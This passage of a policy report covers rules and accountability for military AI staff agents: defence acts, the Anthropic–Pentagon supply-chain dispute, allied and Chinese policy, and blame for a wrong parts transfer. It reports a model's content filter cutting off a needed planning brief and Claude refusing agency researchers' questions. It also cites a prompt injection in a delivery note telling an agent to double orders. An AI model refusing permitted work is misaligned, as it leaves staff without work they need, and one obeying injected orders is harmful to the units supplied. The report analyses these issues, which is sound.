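Congress has passed several measures on military AI in its annual defence authorisation acts, but they do little to regulate AI agents that handle ordinary supply work. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The clearest statement on human judgement in these acts comes from the 2025 one, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

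The act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to covering staff work. It requires a cross-functional team to develop a common way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and a steering committee to consider more advanced AI, including agents. A common assessment would help offices compare models. But if it covers only the model, it won't show a supply officer whether an agent built on that model has the right permissions or notices an order from 2017.

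The defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 was still a bill in the autumn of 2026. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority to run operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that only the Senate text has this provision, so the final act may omit it. Hegseth has separately ordered preparations for such a command by October 2027. The command would focus on autonomous systems such as drones and unmanned vehicles, so staff agents would probably be at most a side issue.

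GAO has also asked Congress to act on older recommendations that the Pentagon has left open. One is for the department to define each of its organisations' duties when they work together on AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. This would help when one office builds a staff agent, another connects it to its own records and a third relies on it.

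### What a supplier can restrict

A company can restrict how the military uses its model by writing limits into the contract, by training the model to refuse some requests, or by keeping the power to change or cut off the service. The Pentagon objects to each of these when it could interfere with a lawful mission.

A company that accepts the "any lawful use" clause can't use its contract to forbid a lawful use just because it considers that use unwise. The clause allows more than it might seem to, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

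The White House's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect the supply office from an overnight model change that makes its tests obsolete. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, interprets this requirement in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

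Refusals are harder to regulate by contract because nobody can list in advance every request that a model will refuse. Some refusals are also useful. The officer wants the truck agent to refuse, for example, if a supplier's delivery note contains an instruction to double every open order. But when a content filter cuts off a planning brief halfway through, as happened with Claude Fable 5.1 in the mission-analysis tests, the staff loses the rest of a document it needed.

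### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes and argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and on March 3, 2026, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations, alleging that the government was retaliating for the company's public statements.

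The August ruling in Anthropic's favour covered only one of the laws at issue, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The California court permanently blocked the measures based on that law. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the court called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The Pentagon could still decide that Anthropic's terms were unsuitable and buy from someone else, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

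On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person" and, in the majority's view, doesn't require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two incidents: researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and the company had told the government that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

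Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found the designation was a response to Anthropic refusing a contract term and had no connection to its public advocacy. The Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but the court considered this harmless.

The government's case had weaknesses. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, many other suppliers could pose a similar risk, because whoever trains a model influences what it will do.

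Anthropic has challenged the ruling. As of November 13, 2026, the designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force, while the California injunction blocked the other one. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. Mondaq adds that contractors have to remove the products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as an active requirement.

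The Pentagon has a good reason to avoid a model that might refuse during an operation. Testing could show how often that happens, and the Pentagon could choose another supplier without labelling the company a risk. The appeals court's reading may encourage suppliers to train their models to refuse less, even when a refusal would protect the user.

OpenAI says the agreement for classified work it announced at the end of February 2026 allows all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit is narrower than the ban Anthropic wanted, which didn't depend on Pentagon policy. OpenAI has also said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. If so, loosening Directive 3000.09 wouldn't loosen the contract. Musk's xAI also accepted an "all lawful use" standard for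 classified systems, according to press reports from the same month.

These disputed terms concern what the military may do with a model, but most failures in staff work happen during uses that everyone considers acceptable. None of the terms would have stopped the truck agent from stripping a depot of parts.

### Britain, NATO and China

British and NATO principles, like the Pentagon's tenets, apply to military AI in general. NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The second requires that a person be clearly responsible for an AI application. Governability includes the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. These principles would apply to the truck agent, but each member state has to turn them into rules for its own forces.

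Britain has gone further in turning principles into specific duties. Its 2022 policy requires clear human responsibility for AI systems throughout their life cycle and a defined means of human control. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on how its organisations must put the policy into practice. Among other things, they must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. A British supply office that wants to know who approved its agent, and on what evidence, would therefore have a named person to ask. This is more useful than another principle, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is good.

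Less is public about China's rules. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China called for human control over weapons and caution about military AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement covers staff agents, and China has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936. The Chinese military may have detailed internal rules that outsiders can't read, so the lack of published rules is weak evidence about what its staffs do.

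### Who answers for a wrong transfer order?

Suppose the truck agent drafts an order for four brake parts from the northern depot. The depot has reserved them for another brigade, but a subagent leaves out the reservation code. The supply officer approves the order, the depot ships the parts, and a week later four of the other brigade's trucks can't move.

A clerk may have built the agent with Agent Designer and never tested it. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 8, 2026, makes developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI writes or changes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that such code counts as unverified until somebody reviews it, and that teams must record which models they used. If the clerk had used AI to write a program that sends transfer orders, the clerk would be accountable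 for its faults. But the instruction governs software development, so it doesn't clearly cover a finished agent's decision about a brake part.

The approving officer is the easiest person to blame, because the officer's name is on the order. Federal law handles this situation fairly well for payments. Section 3528 of Title 31 makes officials who certify a payment liable if it is wrong, but allows relief if they relied on official records and couldn't have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. A transfer between military depots may not involve such a payment, so the rule might not apply.

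Its standard is still useful here. An officer who could see the reservation code and didn't look was careless, but one who saw only the agent's summary and had 40 more drafts waiting has a much better excuse.

Responsibility doesn't clearly pass to the officer's superiors either. The White House memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable at every level, but the duties in that passage concern civil liberties, privacy and lawful surveillance. Military commanders are responsible for their units regardless of the memorandum, but that general responsibility doesn't settle whether a commander should have tested the agent, limited its access or hired another reviewer.

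The owner of the supply system had the best chance to prevent the mistake, because the owner decides which records the agent can read and could have installed software that compares each order with the depot's unreserved stock. The Pentagon's tenets encourage verification and monitoring, which would support such a check, but don't require it. Ownership may be split among the battalion, the depot and the office that runs the database. According to Military Times, Representative Don Bacon told a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon has plenty of people in charge but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

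If the contract included the safeguards the White House ordered, the model's supplier would be at fault for an error caused by a change it made to the model without approval. If the model made an ordinary mistake, neither the strategy nor the memorandum determines who pays for the idle trucks. That would depend on the contract and on whether anyone could prove that the model caused the error, rather than the subagent's instructions or the depot's data. Proving this would probably be impossible without a log of both agents' steps.

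Responsibility is even harder to assign for the sixth part in the original example, which the agent wrongly counted as on its way. The officer approved five correct orders and nobody approved a wrong one, so no one would be at fault under a rule that holds people responsible for what they sign. A rule could instead make the system's owner responsible for making sure someone checks every order more than a year old before the agent counts the part as on its way.
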